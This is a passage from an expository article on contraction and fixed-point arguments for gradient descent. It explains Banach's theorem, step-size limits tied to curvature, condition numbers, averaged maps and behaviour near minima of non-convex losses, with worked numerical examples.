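# Contraction and fixed-point arguments for gradient-based learning, and the step sizes that keep training stable

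## What does it mean for a learning update to be a contraction?

Gradient-based learning fits a model to data by repeatedly making the same kind of small correction to its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model's formula. A straight line through a scatter plot has two parameters, and a large neural network has billions. A loss function f assigns each setting of the parameters a single number, which is higher the worse the model does on the training data. Training means looking for parameters with a low loss.

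Since every update follows the same rule, one can study training as the repetition of a single map from the current parameters to the next ones. This map is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two parameter settings by at most some fixed number less than 1. Stefan Banach proved in his doctoral thesis, published in 1922, that repeating a contraction converges to the same point from every start, with a simple formula that bounds the remaining distance. For gradient descent, the most basic training method, whether the map is a contraction depends on the curvature of the loss and the step size.

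### Training as a repeated map

Consider a model with one parameter, x, which it predicts for every example. The training data are two numbers, 1 and 3. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two examples, which gives f(x) = ½(x − 2)² + ½. This is a parabola with its lowest point at x = 2, the average of the data.

The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Gradient descent moves the opposite way:

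T(x) = x − η∇f(x)

Here T is the update map and η is the step size, or learning rate. In the example the gradient is x − 2, so η = 0.5 gives T(x) = 0.5x + 1. Starting from x = 10, the successive values are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, which approach 2. A second run from −6 goes through −2, 0 and 1. The gap between the two runs starts at 16 and halves at every step, to 8, 4 and 2, so this T is a contraction with factor 0.5.

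The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how fast the slope of the loss changes from place to place. With one parameter it is a single number, the curvature, which equals 1 everywhere in the example. With many parameters the curvature depends on the direction. In certain directions the Hessian just multiplies a vector by a number, called an eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. The loss bends upward where the eigenvalue is positive, as across a valley, and downward where it is negative, as across a ridge. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness of the loss at that point.

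A fixed point of T is a parameter setting that the update leaves unchanged. As the lecture notes *CS726 Optional Lecture* point out, T(x) = x holds exactly when ∇f(x) = 0, because the two sides differ by η∇f(x) and η is not zero. A fixed point need not minimize the loss, even locally. For example, the loss −½x² has its maximum at 0, which is a fixed point, but gradient descent from any other start multiplies the distance from 0 by 1 + η at every step.

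A loss can also have saddle points, where it curves upward in some directions and downward in others. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses the two-parameter loss f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² as an example. Its gradient is zero at the minima (0, 1) and (0, −1), and at the origin, a saddle where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. With a small step size, a run that starts exactly on the x-axis converges to the saddle.

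### Banach's theorem and its proof

Write ‖x − y‖ for the distance between x and y. Suppose that T maps a space into itself and that there is one number q, less than 1, with

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ q‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Suppose also that the space is complete, meaning that any sequence whose terms all eventually become arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space. Ordinary space of any finite dimension is complete. Under these assumptions, T has exactly one fixed point x*, and applying T repeatedly from any starting point x₀ converges to it.

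The proof is short, and Conrad, in *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, gives it in full. Look at the lengths of successive steps. The points xₖ and xₖ₊₁ are the images under T of xₖ₋₁ and xₖ, so each step is at most q times as long as the one before, and the step from xₖ to xₖ₊₁ is at most qᵏ times as long as the first. Everything that the iteration still has to travel after k steps therefore adds up to at most

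(qᵏ + qᵏ⁺¹ + qᵏ⁺² + …)‖x₁ − x₀‖ = qᵏ/(1 − q) · ‖x₁ − x₀‖,

by the formula for a geometric series. This goes to zero as k grows, so the iterates bunch together, and by completeness they converge to some x*. A contraction is continuous, so T(xₖ) converges to T(x*). But T(xₖ) is just xₖ₊₁, which converges to x*, and so T(x*) = x*. As for uniqueness, if there were two fixed points, T would leave the distance between them as it was, while the contraction condition requires it to shrink by the factor q. Only a distance of zero satisfies both.

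The same sum yields two bounds on the remaining error:

‖xₖ − x*‖ ≤ qᵏ/(1 − q) · ‖x₁ − x₀‖

‖xₖ − x*‖ ≤ 1/(1 − q) · ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖

The first bound can be computed after a single step, so it tells us in advance how many steps will be enough. The second uses the length of the current step, and Ryu and Boyd (2016) recommend it in *A Primer on Monotone Operator Methods* as a stopping rule that involves no guesswork. In the example, T(x) = 0.5x + 1 starting from x = 10, the first step has length 4, so the first bound after three steps is 0.125/0.5 × 4 = 1. The third iterate is 3, which is 1 away from the fixed point. The next step has length 0.5, so the second bound is also 2 × 0.5 = 1. Both bounds are exact here because the map is a straight line with a slope between 0 and 1.

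For curved maps, the advance bound can greatly overestimate the number of steps needed. Conrad applies the cosine function (in radians) repeatedly, starting from 0, with q = 0.8415. To guarantee an error below 0.001, the advance bound requires 51 steps, whereas a bound based on the steps actually taken requires only 22. Both bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − q), which is large when q is close to 1. With q = 0.999, a step of length 0.001 is compatible with a remaining distance of 1.

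### What goes wrong without a single factor q

With a step size of 2, the update in the same example becomes T(x) = 4 − x, and a parameter that starts at 10 alternates between −6 and 10 forever. This step size is the stability limit for this loss, which is 2 divided by the curvature. T preserves every distance, so it is a nonexpansive map, one that never increases the distance between two points. It has a fixed point at 2, but the iteration never approaches it. Other nonexpansive maps, such as T(x) = x + 1, have no fixed point.

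Even if T brings every pair of distinct points closer together, iterating it may not converge. Conrad's counterexample is T(x) = √(x² + 1). This map sends 0 and 1 to 1 and 1.414, cutting the distance between them from 1 to 0.414. But it sends 100 and 101 to points 0.99995 apart, and the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 1 further out, so no single q below 1 works for all pairs. T has no fixed point, since √(x² + 1) is always larger than x.

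Starting from 0, the value after k steps is √k. After 10,000 steps the iteration has reached 100 and is moving by about 0.005 per step. It will grow without bound, although someone watching only the step lengths would think it had nearly converged. Gradient descent with step size 1 produces exactly this map on a loss whose slope is x − √(x² + 1). That loss is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, and it keeps decreasing as x increases, but ever more slowly.

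Michael Edelstein showed that strict shrinking of every distance does guarantee a unique fixed point and convergence to it if the space is compact, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded. Compactness keeps the iterates from escaping. Conrad also proves this result. It gives no estimate of the speed of convergence, because without q there is no geometric series to add up.

Restricting the space can also give a q below 1. The cosine function is not a contraction on the whole line, since its slope reaches 1 in absolute value, but it maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, and its slope there never exceeds 0.8415 in absolute value. The update must map the region into itself because a factor q that holds only in that region is of no use if the update can move the parameters outside it.

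### The choice of distance

Banach's theorem does not specify how to measure distance. A norm assigns a length to every vector. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, but other norms weight the coordinates differently or count only the largest in absolute value. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, therefore call an iteration contracting if its update map is a contraction in some metric, meaning some consistent notion of distance.

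Whether an update is a contraction can depend on the choice of norm. Let A be the linear map that sends (a, b) to (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b). Both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, so its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is 0.5. When the spectral radius is below 1, repeatedly applying the map eventually shrinks every vector, though some may grow first. The table shows the size of (0, 1) under repeated application of A, measured by Euclidean length and by a second norm, the larger of |a| and 8|b|.

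| Step | Vector | Euclidean length | Larger of \|a\| and 8\|b\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 8 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 | 2 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.51 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.03125) | 0.63 | 0.625 |

A is a contraction in the weighted norm, with q = 0.5 + 2/8 = 0.75, but not in the Euclidean norm, where it doubles the vector's length at first. Raising the weight from 8 to 800 would lower q to 0.5025.

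A lemma in *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2025) states that for every matrix and any δ > 0, there is a norm in which the matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral radius plus δ. The tutorial sheet *Fast Solvers* (2007) indicates how to build this norm by changing coordinates to make the matrix triangular, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal, and then rescaling the coordinates until the off-diagonal entries are negligible. In every norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector is at least the spectral radius.

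On a quadratic loss, whose Hessian H is the same everywhere, each update of plain gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by the matrix I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and η is the step size. This matrix is symmetric because the Hessian is. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) shows that the largest factor by which a symmetric matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length equals the matrix's spectral radius. Momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into the next one, makes the update matrix asymmetric.

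*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) analyzes momentum with a single parameter and a curvature of 5. The update matrix has a spectral radius of 0.949, but it can stretch a vector about 5.1 times in the first step, and the accumulated stretch stays above 1 for about 30 steps. The first stretch is this large partly because the matrix acts on the parameter together with a running sum of past gradients, which has different units. Multiplying that sum by the step size puts both in the parameter's units and reduces the first stretch to about 1.4, which is still above 1. The updates nevertheless converge, and this can be shown without changing the norm, because Conrad proves that a map converges to a unique fixed point if some fixed number of its steps together form a contraction.

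A suitable choice of distance can make a map a contraction even when its iterates diverge in the ordinary sense. Conrad mentions the map x → 2x, which, applied repeatedly, sends every number except 0 off to infinity. By a converse of Banach's theorem, there is a complete metric on the number line in which this map is a contraction, so the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, … converges to 0. Such a metric has no connection with ordinary distance and would be useless for judging a training run.

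*A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) proves roughly the following result. If a continuous map converges from every start to a unique fixed point, and draws in a whole neighbourhood of that point together, then for any factor between 0 and 1 there is a metric in which the map contracts by that factor. Closeness in the new metric also guarantees an approximate fixed point in the original one. So a proof by contraction always exists for such maps, but the general argument does not help to find it, because it assumes the convergence that one would like to prove.

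However, a contraction has at most one fixed point, whichever metric is used. The loss that Lee and colleagues use has three points of zero gradient, all of which are fixed points of the update map, so the map cannot be a contraction on the whole plane.

### Three things called stability

Writers on training use the word "stability" for different properties that are easy to confuse. In contraction arguments, it means that the iterates return to a fixed point after a disturbance. Davydov and Bullo use the word in this sense, which is also its meaning in the phrase "stability limit".

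But people often call training stable when the loss falls at every step. The momentum example above has the first property, but its loss doesn't fall at every step. If it starts at parameter value 1 with no accumulated gradients, the next two values are 0.1 and −0.8. The loss falls from 2.5 to 0.025 and then rises to 1.6, although the parameter still converges to 0. With the map √(x² + 1), the loss falls at every step, but there is no fixed point to return to.

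Finally, algorithmic stability is how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Suppose 103 replaces the 3 in the earlier examples 1 and 3. With a step size of 0.5, the contraction factor is still 0.5, but the update becomes T(x) = 0.5x + 26 and its fixed point moves from 2 to 52. With a hundred examples, the same replacement would move the fixed point by only 1, and the contraction factor would again be 0.5.

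## When is a gradient step a contraction, and where does the step-size limit come from?

Gradient descent on a parabola converges when the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature. For a convex loss whose curvature varies, the limit is 2/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature in any direction and at any point. Below this limit, the update is a contraction if the curvature also stays above some positive number. If the loss is flat in some directions, gradient descent still converges as long as a minimum exists, but the minimum it reaches can depend on the starting point, and convergence can be extremely slow.

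### From one parabola to many directions

Take the loss f(x) = ½a(x − x*)², a parabola with curvature a > 0 and its minimum at x*. Its gradient is a(x − x*), so one update gives

T(x) − x* = (1 − ηa)(x − x*).

Each step multiplies the error, x − x*, by the constant factor 1 − ηa. With a step size below 1/a, the factor is between 0 and 1, and the parameter approaches the minimum from one side. A step size of 1/a reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/a and 2/a, the factor is negative but greater than −1, so the parameter jumps over the minimum every time and lands closer to it. At 2/a, the factor is −1, as in the earlier run that alternated between 10 and −6. Above 2/a, each jump is longer than the last. The update also multiplies the distance between any two parameter settings by |1 − ηa|, so it is a contraction exactly when 0 < η < 2/a.

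The Hessian of a quadratic loss with many parameters is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors that can serve as coordinate axes. Along these axes the loss is a sum of parabolas whose curvatures are the eigenvalues. Gradient descent runs on each parabola independently, but with the same step size η, and an eigenvalue λ gives the factor 1 − ηλ. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the largest one, called the sharpness, sets the step-size limit. A negative eigenvalue gives a factor above 1 for every positive step size.

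Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1, so the step-size limit is 2/20 = 0.1. Their gradient descent runs converge with a step size of 0.09 and diverge with 0.11. The table adds 0.05, which is 1 divided by the sharpness, and 2/21 ≈ 0.0952, which is the best choice. For each direction, it gives the factor that multiplies the error at each step and the number of steps needed to cut the error to a thousandth.

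| Step size | Factor, curvature 20 | Steps | Factor, curvature 1 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 135 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 31 | 0.91 | 74 |
| 0.0952 | −0.905 | 70 | 0.905 | 70 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | never | 0.89 | 60 |

A step size of 0.05 removes the steep error in one step but needs 135 steps for the shallow error. Larger step sizes shrink the shallow error faster and the steep error more slowly, until both shrink at the same rate at 2/21. Above 2/21 the steep error shrinks more slowly than the shallow one, and at 0.1 it stops shrinking. The best step size, 2/21, is therefore less than 5% below the limit of 0.1.

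At a step size of 0.11, the error in the steep direction grows more than a thousandfold in 38 steps. A falling loss does not prove that the step size is below the limit, because this growth can stay hidden for a while. If a run starts with an error of 1 in the shallow direction and one millionth in the steep direction, the loss falls for 40 steps before it begins to rise.

### Any strongly convex loss

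Most losses are not quadratic, and their curvature varies from point to point, but two conditions can bound it. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved; for a convex loss, this means the curvature never exceeds L. A loss is μ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least μ > 0 in every direction at every point. *A Fixed-Point of View on Gradient Methods for Big Data* gives the example of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Adding ½λ‖x‖² to a loss adds λ to every eigenvalue of its Hessian, so μ is at least λ here, even if the unpenalized loss is flat in some directions.

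To see whether the update is a contraction, compare where it sends two points:

T(y) − T(x) = (y − x) − η(∇f(y) − ∇f(x)).

On a quadratic, the difference between the gradients is just the Hessian times y − x. For other losses, imagine walking in a straight line from x to y. At each point on the way, the gradient changes at a rate equal to the local Hessian times y − x. Adding up these changes gives

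∇f(y) − ∇f(x) = A(y − x), where A = ∫₀¹ ∇²f(x + s(y − x)) ds.

The matrix A is the average of the Hessians along the line. Each of those Hessians has curvature between μ and L in every direction, so their average does too. Larsson and Michelusi (2025), in *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, call this the mean Hessian theorem and also prove a version for losses that have a gradient everywhere but no Hessian.

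Substituting A into the first equation gives T(y) − T(x) = (I − ηA)(y − x). A is different for each pair of points, but its eigenvalues always lie between μ and L. The matrix I − ηA is symmetric, so the most it can stretch a vector is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Its eigenvalues have the form 1 − ηλ, with λ between μ and L. Plotted against λ, the size of 1 − ηλ is V-shaped, so it is largest at one end of the interval. Therefore

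‖T(y) − T(x)‖ ≤ max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηL|) · ‖y − x‖.

This factor is below 1 exactly when 0 < η < 2/L. Banach's theorem then guarantees a single fixed point, which is the minimum, and the distance to it shrinks by at least this factor at every step. Kim (2024), in *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent*, traces the bound on the distance to the minimum to a 1963 paper by Boris Polyak.

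When there is only one parameter, the mean value theorem lets us replace the average A with the Hessian at some single point between x and y. Larsson and Michelusi point out that doing this with more parameters is a common mistake. For example, between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both components of the gradient of the loss ½x² + ⅓x³ + ½y² + ¼y⁴ rise by 2. The curvature that matches this rise occurs halfway along the line for the first component but 0.577 of the way along for the second, so no single point on the line has a Hessian that fits both. *A Fixed-Point of View on Gradient Methods for Big Data* uses the Hessian at a single point in its proof of the contraction factor, but the factor is still right because the averaged Hessian obeys the same bounds.

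### The best step size and the condition number

For small step sizes the contraction factor is 1 − ημ, which falls as η grows. For large ones it is ηL − 1, which rises. The two are equal at η = 2/(μ + L), where the factor takes its smallest value:

q = (L − μ)/(L + μ) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), with κ = L/μ.

The ratio κ is the condition number of the loss. In the example κ is 20, so q is 19/21, or about 0.905, and each additional correct digit takes about 23 steps. For large κ, q is close to 1 − 2/κ, and cutting the error to a thousandth takes about 3.45κ steps, or about 3,450 when κ is 1,000.

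Larsson and Michelusi note that every contraction factor between the smallest achievable value and 1 comes from two step sizes, one on each side of the best. In the example, 0.05 and 0.0975 both give a factor of 0.95, but 0.05 is safer. If the largest curvature is really 21 instead of 20, then 0.05 still gives 0.95, while 0.0975 multiplies the error in the steepest direction by −1.05 at each step and the run diverges. The best step size itself leaves little room for error when the condition number κ is large. At κ = 1,000, it is only 0.1% below the limit. Using it instead of the much safer 1/L roughly halves the number of steps.

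No analysis that uses only μ and L can improve on the contraction factor. Larsson and Michelusi show this with the two-parameter loss ½μx₁² + ½Lx₂². Each step multiplies the error by exactly |1 − ημ| if the run starts on the first axis, and by |1 − ηL| if it starts on the second. The software package PEPit confirms the result numerically by computing the worst case over all losses with a given μ and L and all pairs of starting points. For L = 1, μ = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the squared distance between the two points is multiplied by 0.81 in the worst case, which equals (1 − 0.1)².

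Some published proofs give weaker contraction factors because they apply the bounds μ and L separately. For a step size of 1/L, *CS726 Optional Lecture* derives the factor √(1 − μ/L), whereas using the averaged Hessian gives 1 − μ/L. With κ = 20, the weaker factor guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after 270 steps, although 135 are enough.

The limit 2/L is also exact only for the worst case. On the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, a run that starts exactly on the shallow axis converges even with a step size of 0.11, but the slightest rounding error in the steep direction will eventually make it diverge. The limit also applies only to constant step sizes. Rotaru, Glineur and Patrinos (2024), in *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent*, point to recent work in which longer steps give better worst-case rates.

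### Convex losses with flat directions

Suppose a model with two parameters, x and y, predicts x + y, and its only training example is the number 2. The loss is ½(x + y − 2)², and every point on the line x + y = 2 minimizes it. The Hessian has eigenvalue 2 across this line and 0 along it. The two components of the gradient are always equal, so gradient descent never changes x − y. With a step size below 1, a run from (0, 0) converges to (1, 1), and a run from (3, 1) converges to (2, 0). Any linear model with more parameters than examples also has directions along which the loss doesn't change.

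With μ = 0, the contraction factor equals 1 for every step size up to 2/L. The update is then nonexpansive, which is not enough for convergence, as the earlier map x → 4 − x showed. But a step size below 2/L gives the update a further property. Let R be the update with the limiting step size, R(x) = x − (2/L)∇f(x). The averaged Hessian A now has eigenvalues between 0 and L, so those of I − (2/L)A lie between −1 and 1, and R is nonexpansive. A shorter gradient step goes only part of the way from x to R(x):

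T(x) = (1 − θ)x + θR(x), with θ = ηL/2.

A map T is averaged if T = (1 − θ)I + θR, where I is the identity, R is nonexpansive and θ is strictly between 0 and 1. As *Inertial Krasnoselskii-Mann Iterations* (2022) also finds, gradient descent with step size η on a convex L-smooth loss is averaged with θ = ηL/2, which is below 1 exactly when η is below 2/L.

Second derivatives are not necessary here either. The Baillon–Haddad theorem, which *Characterizations of inexact proximal operators* (2026) states, implies that the gradient of a convex L-smooth loss satisfies

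⟨x − y, ∇f(x) − ∇f(y)⟩ ≥ (1/L)‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Expanding ‖R(x) − R(y)‖² and inserting this inequality shows that R is nonexpansive.

The Krasnoselskii–Mann theorem, which goes back to papers of 1953 and 1955, applies to every averaged map that has at least one fixed point. It states that repeating the map converges to a fixed point from any start. The core of the proof in *CS726 Optional Lecture* is an inequality that holds for every fixed point x*:

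‖T(x) − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − ((1 − θ)/θ) · ‖T(x) − x‖².

R(x) is no further from the fixed point x* than x is, so it lies on or inside the circle around x* that passes through x. T(x) lies on the straight line between x and R(x). If those two points are different, T(x) is inside the circle and therefore closer to x* than x was. Every step that moves the parameters therefore brings them closer to every fixed point.

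Distances cannot be negative, so the squared step lengths have a finite sum and the step lengths tend to zero. The iterates also stay in a bounded region, so some subsequence converges. Its limit is a fixed point because the step lengths tend to zero. The distance from the iterates to this fixed point never increases, so the whole sequence converges to it.

The theorem applies only if a fixed point exists. The earlier map x → x + 1 is averaged, since x + 1 is halfway between x and x + 2, but it has no fixed point. It is gradient descent with step size 1 on the loss −x, which has no minimum.

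Convergence can also be very slow. For example, the loss ¼x⁴ has curvature of at most 3 between −1 and 1. With a step size of 1/3, gradient descent starting from 1 needs about 150 steps to reach 0.1, about 15,000 to reach 0.01 and about 1.5 million to reach 0.001. Each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many steps as the one before, because the curvature falls to zero at the minimum.

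*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cites a result by Yurii Nesterov that convergence to the minimum can be arbitrarily slow on convex L-smooth losses. According to Kim, the strongest guarantee after any number of steps is that the distance to a minimum has not increased.

The loss itself does have a guaranteed rate. Kim proved the exact worst case, which Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle had conjectured. After N steps with a step size below 2/L,

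f(x_N) − f(x*) ≤ max(1/(1 + 2NηL), (1 − ηL)²ᴺ) · ½L‖x₀ − x*‖².

The first term comes from losses so gently sloped that gradient descent makes slow progress, and longer steps reduce it. The second term is what remains after repeated overshooting on a parabola of curvature L. After 100 steps, the bound is 0.50% of ½L‖x₀ − x*‖² for a step size of 1/L and 0.26% for 1.9/L, but 13% for 1.99/L. Rotaru and colleagues prove that the same factor bounds the squared length of the gradient after the same number of steps, relative to the initial gap between the loss and its minimum.

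### The descent lemma

Checking whether the loss falls during a single run leads to the same step-size limit, without using contraction. Lecture notes for MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025) derive the limit this way, by integrating the slope of the loss along a step.

At the start of a gradient step the loss falls at a rate set by the gradient ∇f(x). After a fraction t of the step, the parameters have moved a distance of tη‖∇f(x)‖, so the gradient of an L-smooth loss has changed by at most L times that. Adding up the worst case from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

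f(T(x)) ≤ f(x) − η‖∇f(x)‖² + ½Lη²‖∇f(x)‖² = f(x) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

The first term after f(x) is the decrease that a constant slope would produce. The second is the most that curvature can add to the loss. The first is proportional to η and the second to η², and their sizes are equal at η = 2/L. For any smaller step size the loss is certain to fall, unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed decrease is greatest at η = 1/L, where it is ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

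Both arguments require a step size below 2/L because both must hold for the parabola ½Lx². On this parabola, a step of size 2/L takes x to −x, which is equally far from the minimum and has the same loss. A proof that assumes only that the curvature is at most L therefore can't guarantee that such a step reduces either the distance or the loss.

However, the two arguments lead to different step sizes. The descent lemma gives 1/L because it covers only one step and assumes the largest curvature throughout. The contraction argument also accounts for the shallow directions, through μ, and gives 2/(μ + L). On the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, gradient descent needs 135 steps with the first step size, 0.05, and 70 with the second, 0.0952.

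The descent lemma applies more widely because it does not require the loss to be convex. It guarantees that the loss falls even on the earlier example −½x², where any two runs move further apart.

### The shape of the loss curve just below the limit

People often decide when to stop training by looking at the loss curve, the plot of loss against steps. If the curve is convex, each drop is no larger than the one before it, so a plateau cannot be followed by a sudden fall. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025) proved in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* that gradient descent on a convex L-smooth loss always produces a convex loss curve for step sizes up to 1.75/L. Between 1.75/L and 2/L the loss still falls at every step, but the curve need not be convex.

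Their counterexample has one parameter and L = 1. The loss is ½x² for x up to 1 and continues from there as the straight line x − ½. Starting at x = −1.8 with a step size of 1.9, the next two values of x are 1.62 and −0.28. The loss goes from 1.62 to 1.12 to 0.04, so the second drop, 1.08, is larger than the first, 0.50. The first drop is small because the step crosses the minimum and lands high on the other side. The slope there is 1, compared with 1.62 on a full parabola, so the second step overshoots much less. With a step size of exactly 1.75, both drops are 0.77.

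The proof of the positive result applies a standard inequality for convex L-smooth losses to three pairs of points taken from x₀, x₁ and x₂, and adds up the results with suitable weights. The first drop minus the second then comes out as at least

(7/(8L) − η/2) · ‖∇f(x₁) − ∇f(x₀)‖²

plus another squared term. The bracket is nonnegative exactly when η is at most 1.75/L.

*Convexity of Optimization Curves* (Le, 2025) shows that the loss curve of a convex quadratic is convex for step sizes up to 2/L, so a quadratic could not have served as the counterexample. The loss in each eigenvector direction shrinks by the constant factor (1 − ηλ)² per step, so its drops shrink too, and so do the drops in the total loss. The paper also extends the 1.75/L result to losses whose curvature is bounded only where the loss is no higher than at the start.

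Le proves that if each gradient can be off by a fixed percentage, no step size, however small, guarantees a convex loss curve, even when the loss is a parabola. For example, if the first gradient is 10% too small and the second is 10% too large, then with very short steps the second drop in loss is about 22% larger than the first, so the curve is not convex.

The length of the gradient changes in a more regular way than the loss curve. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, for exact gradients, it never increases with step sizes up to and including 2/L. *Extragradient Method* (2021) derives the same result from the theory of averaged maps. A nonexpansive update cannot increase the distance between successive iterates, and this distance is η times the length of the gradient. In the counterexample with step size 1.9, the gradient's length falls from 1.8 to 1 to 0.28.

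The same loss also shows that exceeding the limit does not always make the parameters diverge. With a step size of 2.1, each step near the minimum multiplies the error by −1.1, so the run cannot settle there. But the slope stops growing once the parameter passes 1, and the next step then lowers the parameter by 2.1. A run that starts at −1.8 jumps back and forth across the minimum indefinitely, never getting further from it than its second value, 1.98.

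## What can still be guaranteed when the loss is not convex?

A non-convex loss usually has several points of zero gradient, so the gradient update cannot be a contraction everywhere. It can still be a contraction near a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, if the step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness there. Models with more parameters than their data can determine generally lack such minima, because their best parameter settings form continuous curves or surfaces. For these models, one can prove that the loss or the prediction errors converge, under conditions that real networks meet only partly. Gradient descent from a random start also has zero probability of converging to most kinds of saddle point.

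### Contraction near a minimum

The Jacobian of an update map is the matrix of its first derivatives, which describes how the update changes very small displacements. A theorem usually credited to Alexander Ostrowski states that if the Jacobian at a fixed point x* has a spectral radius below 1, runs that start close enough to x* converge to it. This works because, in a suitable norm, the Jacobian multiplies the length of every vector by at most a constant below 1. Close to x*, the update differs from its linear approximation by much less than the distance to x*, so the distance, measured in that norm, shrinks at every step.

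For gradient descent, the Jacobian at x* is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss at x*. This is the same matrix as for a quadratic loss, so the theorem applies if H has only positive eigenvalues and η is below 2 divided by the sharpness at x*.

How close to x* a run must start depends on how quickly the curvature changes. Suppose the Hessian changes by at most M times the distance moved, and let l be the smallest curvature at x*. From a point at distance r, the average Hessian along the line back to x* has eigenvalues of at least l − Mr/2, because points on that line are on average r/2 away from x*. This bound is positive whenever r is less than 2l/M. If the curvature in that ball is at most L, any step size below 2/L brings the run closer to x*. *Optimization Landscape of Gradient Descent for Discrete-time Static Output Feedback* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the radius 2l/M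 to prove that gradient descent converges to local minima when tuning a feedback controller, with step sizes up to 1/L.

Two runs in this ball both approach x*, but they need not get closer to each other at every step. The curvature must be positive everywhere between them for that to happen, and the bound on the Hessian ensures this only within l/M of x*, which is half the ball's radius.

The loss f(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½x², which has two valleys with a hump between them, lets us compare these conditions with how gradient descent behaves. Its gradient, x³ − x, is zero at −1, 0 and 1, and its curvature is 3x² − 1. The minima at −1 and 1 have curvature 2, so η must be below 1 for the update to contract near them. At 0 the curvature is −1, so the update moves nearby points away from 0 whatever the step size.

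With η = 0.1, the update is T(x) = 1.1x − 0.1x³, and its slope is 1.1 − 0.3x². The slope lies strictly between −1 and 1 when |x| is between about 0.577 and 2.646. Banach's theorem applies on the interval from 0.6 to 2.6, for example, because T maps it into itself and the slope there never exceeds 0.992 in absolute value. The largest ball that satisfies the radius formula is smaller, extending from 0.543 to 1.457, because the curvature changes faster further from 0 and M therefore has to grow with the ball.

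Every start between 0 and 3.317 leads to the minimum at 1, and every start between −3.317 and 0 leads to the minimum at −1. From starts further out, the first step can cross the local maximum at 0.

| Start | Next three values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.61 | converges to 1 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.64, 0.68 | converges to 1 |
| 3.5 | −0.44, −0.47, −0.51 | converges to −1 |
| 4.5 | −4.16, 2.63, 1.07 | converges to 1 |
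| 5 | −7, 26.6, −1,853 | diverges |

The basin of attraction of a minimum, the set of starting points that lead to it, can thus consist of several separate pieces. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, use the same step size on the earlier loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which adds an upward-curving direction, x, to this double well in y. They restrict y to values between −1.915 and 1.915, where the sign of its starting value determines which minimum the run reaches.

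### Models that can fit their data in many ways

If a model with two parameters, a and b, predicts their product ab, and its only training example is the number 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, explain that this is typical. A model with m parameters that matches n numbers satisfies n equations, and if m is larger than n, the solutions typically form a continuous set of dimension m − n.

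When the solutions form a curve, each one is a fixed point of the update. A contraction has at most one fixed point, so the update cannot be a contraction in any metric. This holds even in a small region around one solution, because the region contains others. The Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0 along the curve, so the Jacobian of the update has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Ostrowski's theorem requires every eigenvalue to be less than 1 in absolute value, so it does not apply.

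Flat directions are harmless if they are straight. *Convergence Rates for Multi-classs Logistic Regression Near Minimum* (Nwaigwe and Rychlik, 2020) analyzes a convex example, a model that assigns probabilities to several classes. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes none of the model's predictions. Requiring the weights to average zero across classes removes this freedom, and the minimum is then unique if the inputs vary in every direction and the training targets give every class a positive probability. The condition number of the Hessian, restricted to the remaining directions, determines how fast gradient descent converges near this minimum.

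The curve ab = 1 bends, so we cannot restrict the problem to a flat subspace in the same way. The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit the example exactly, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.158. The loss is also positive between any two solutions on the same branch, however close they are, whereas a convex loss would be zero there. *Fit without fear* (2021) therefore concludes that convexity, even in a small neighbourhood, cannot be the basis for analyzing over-parameterized models (those with more parameters than constraints).

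### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

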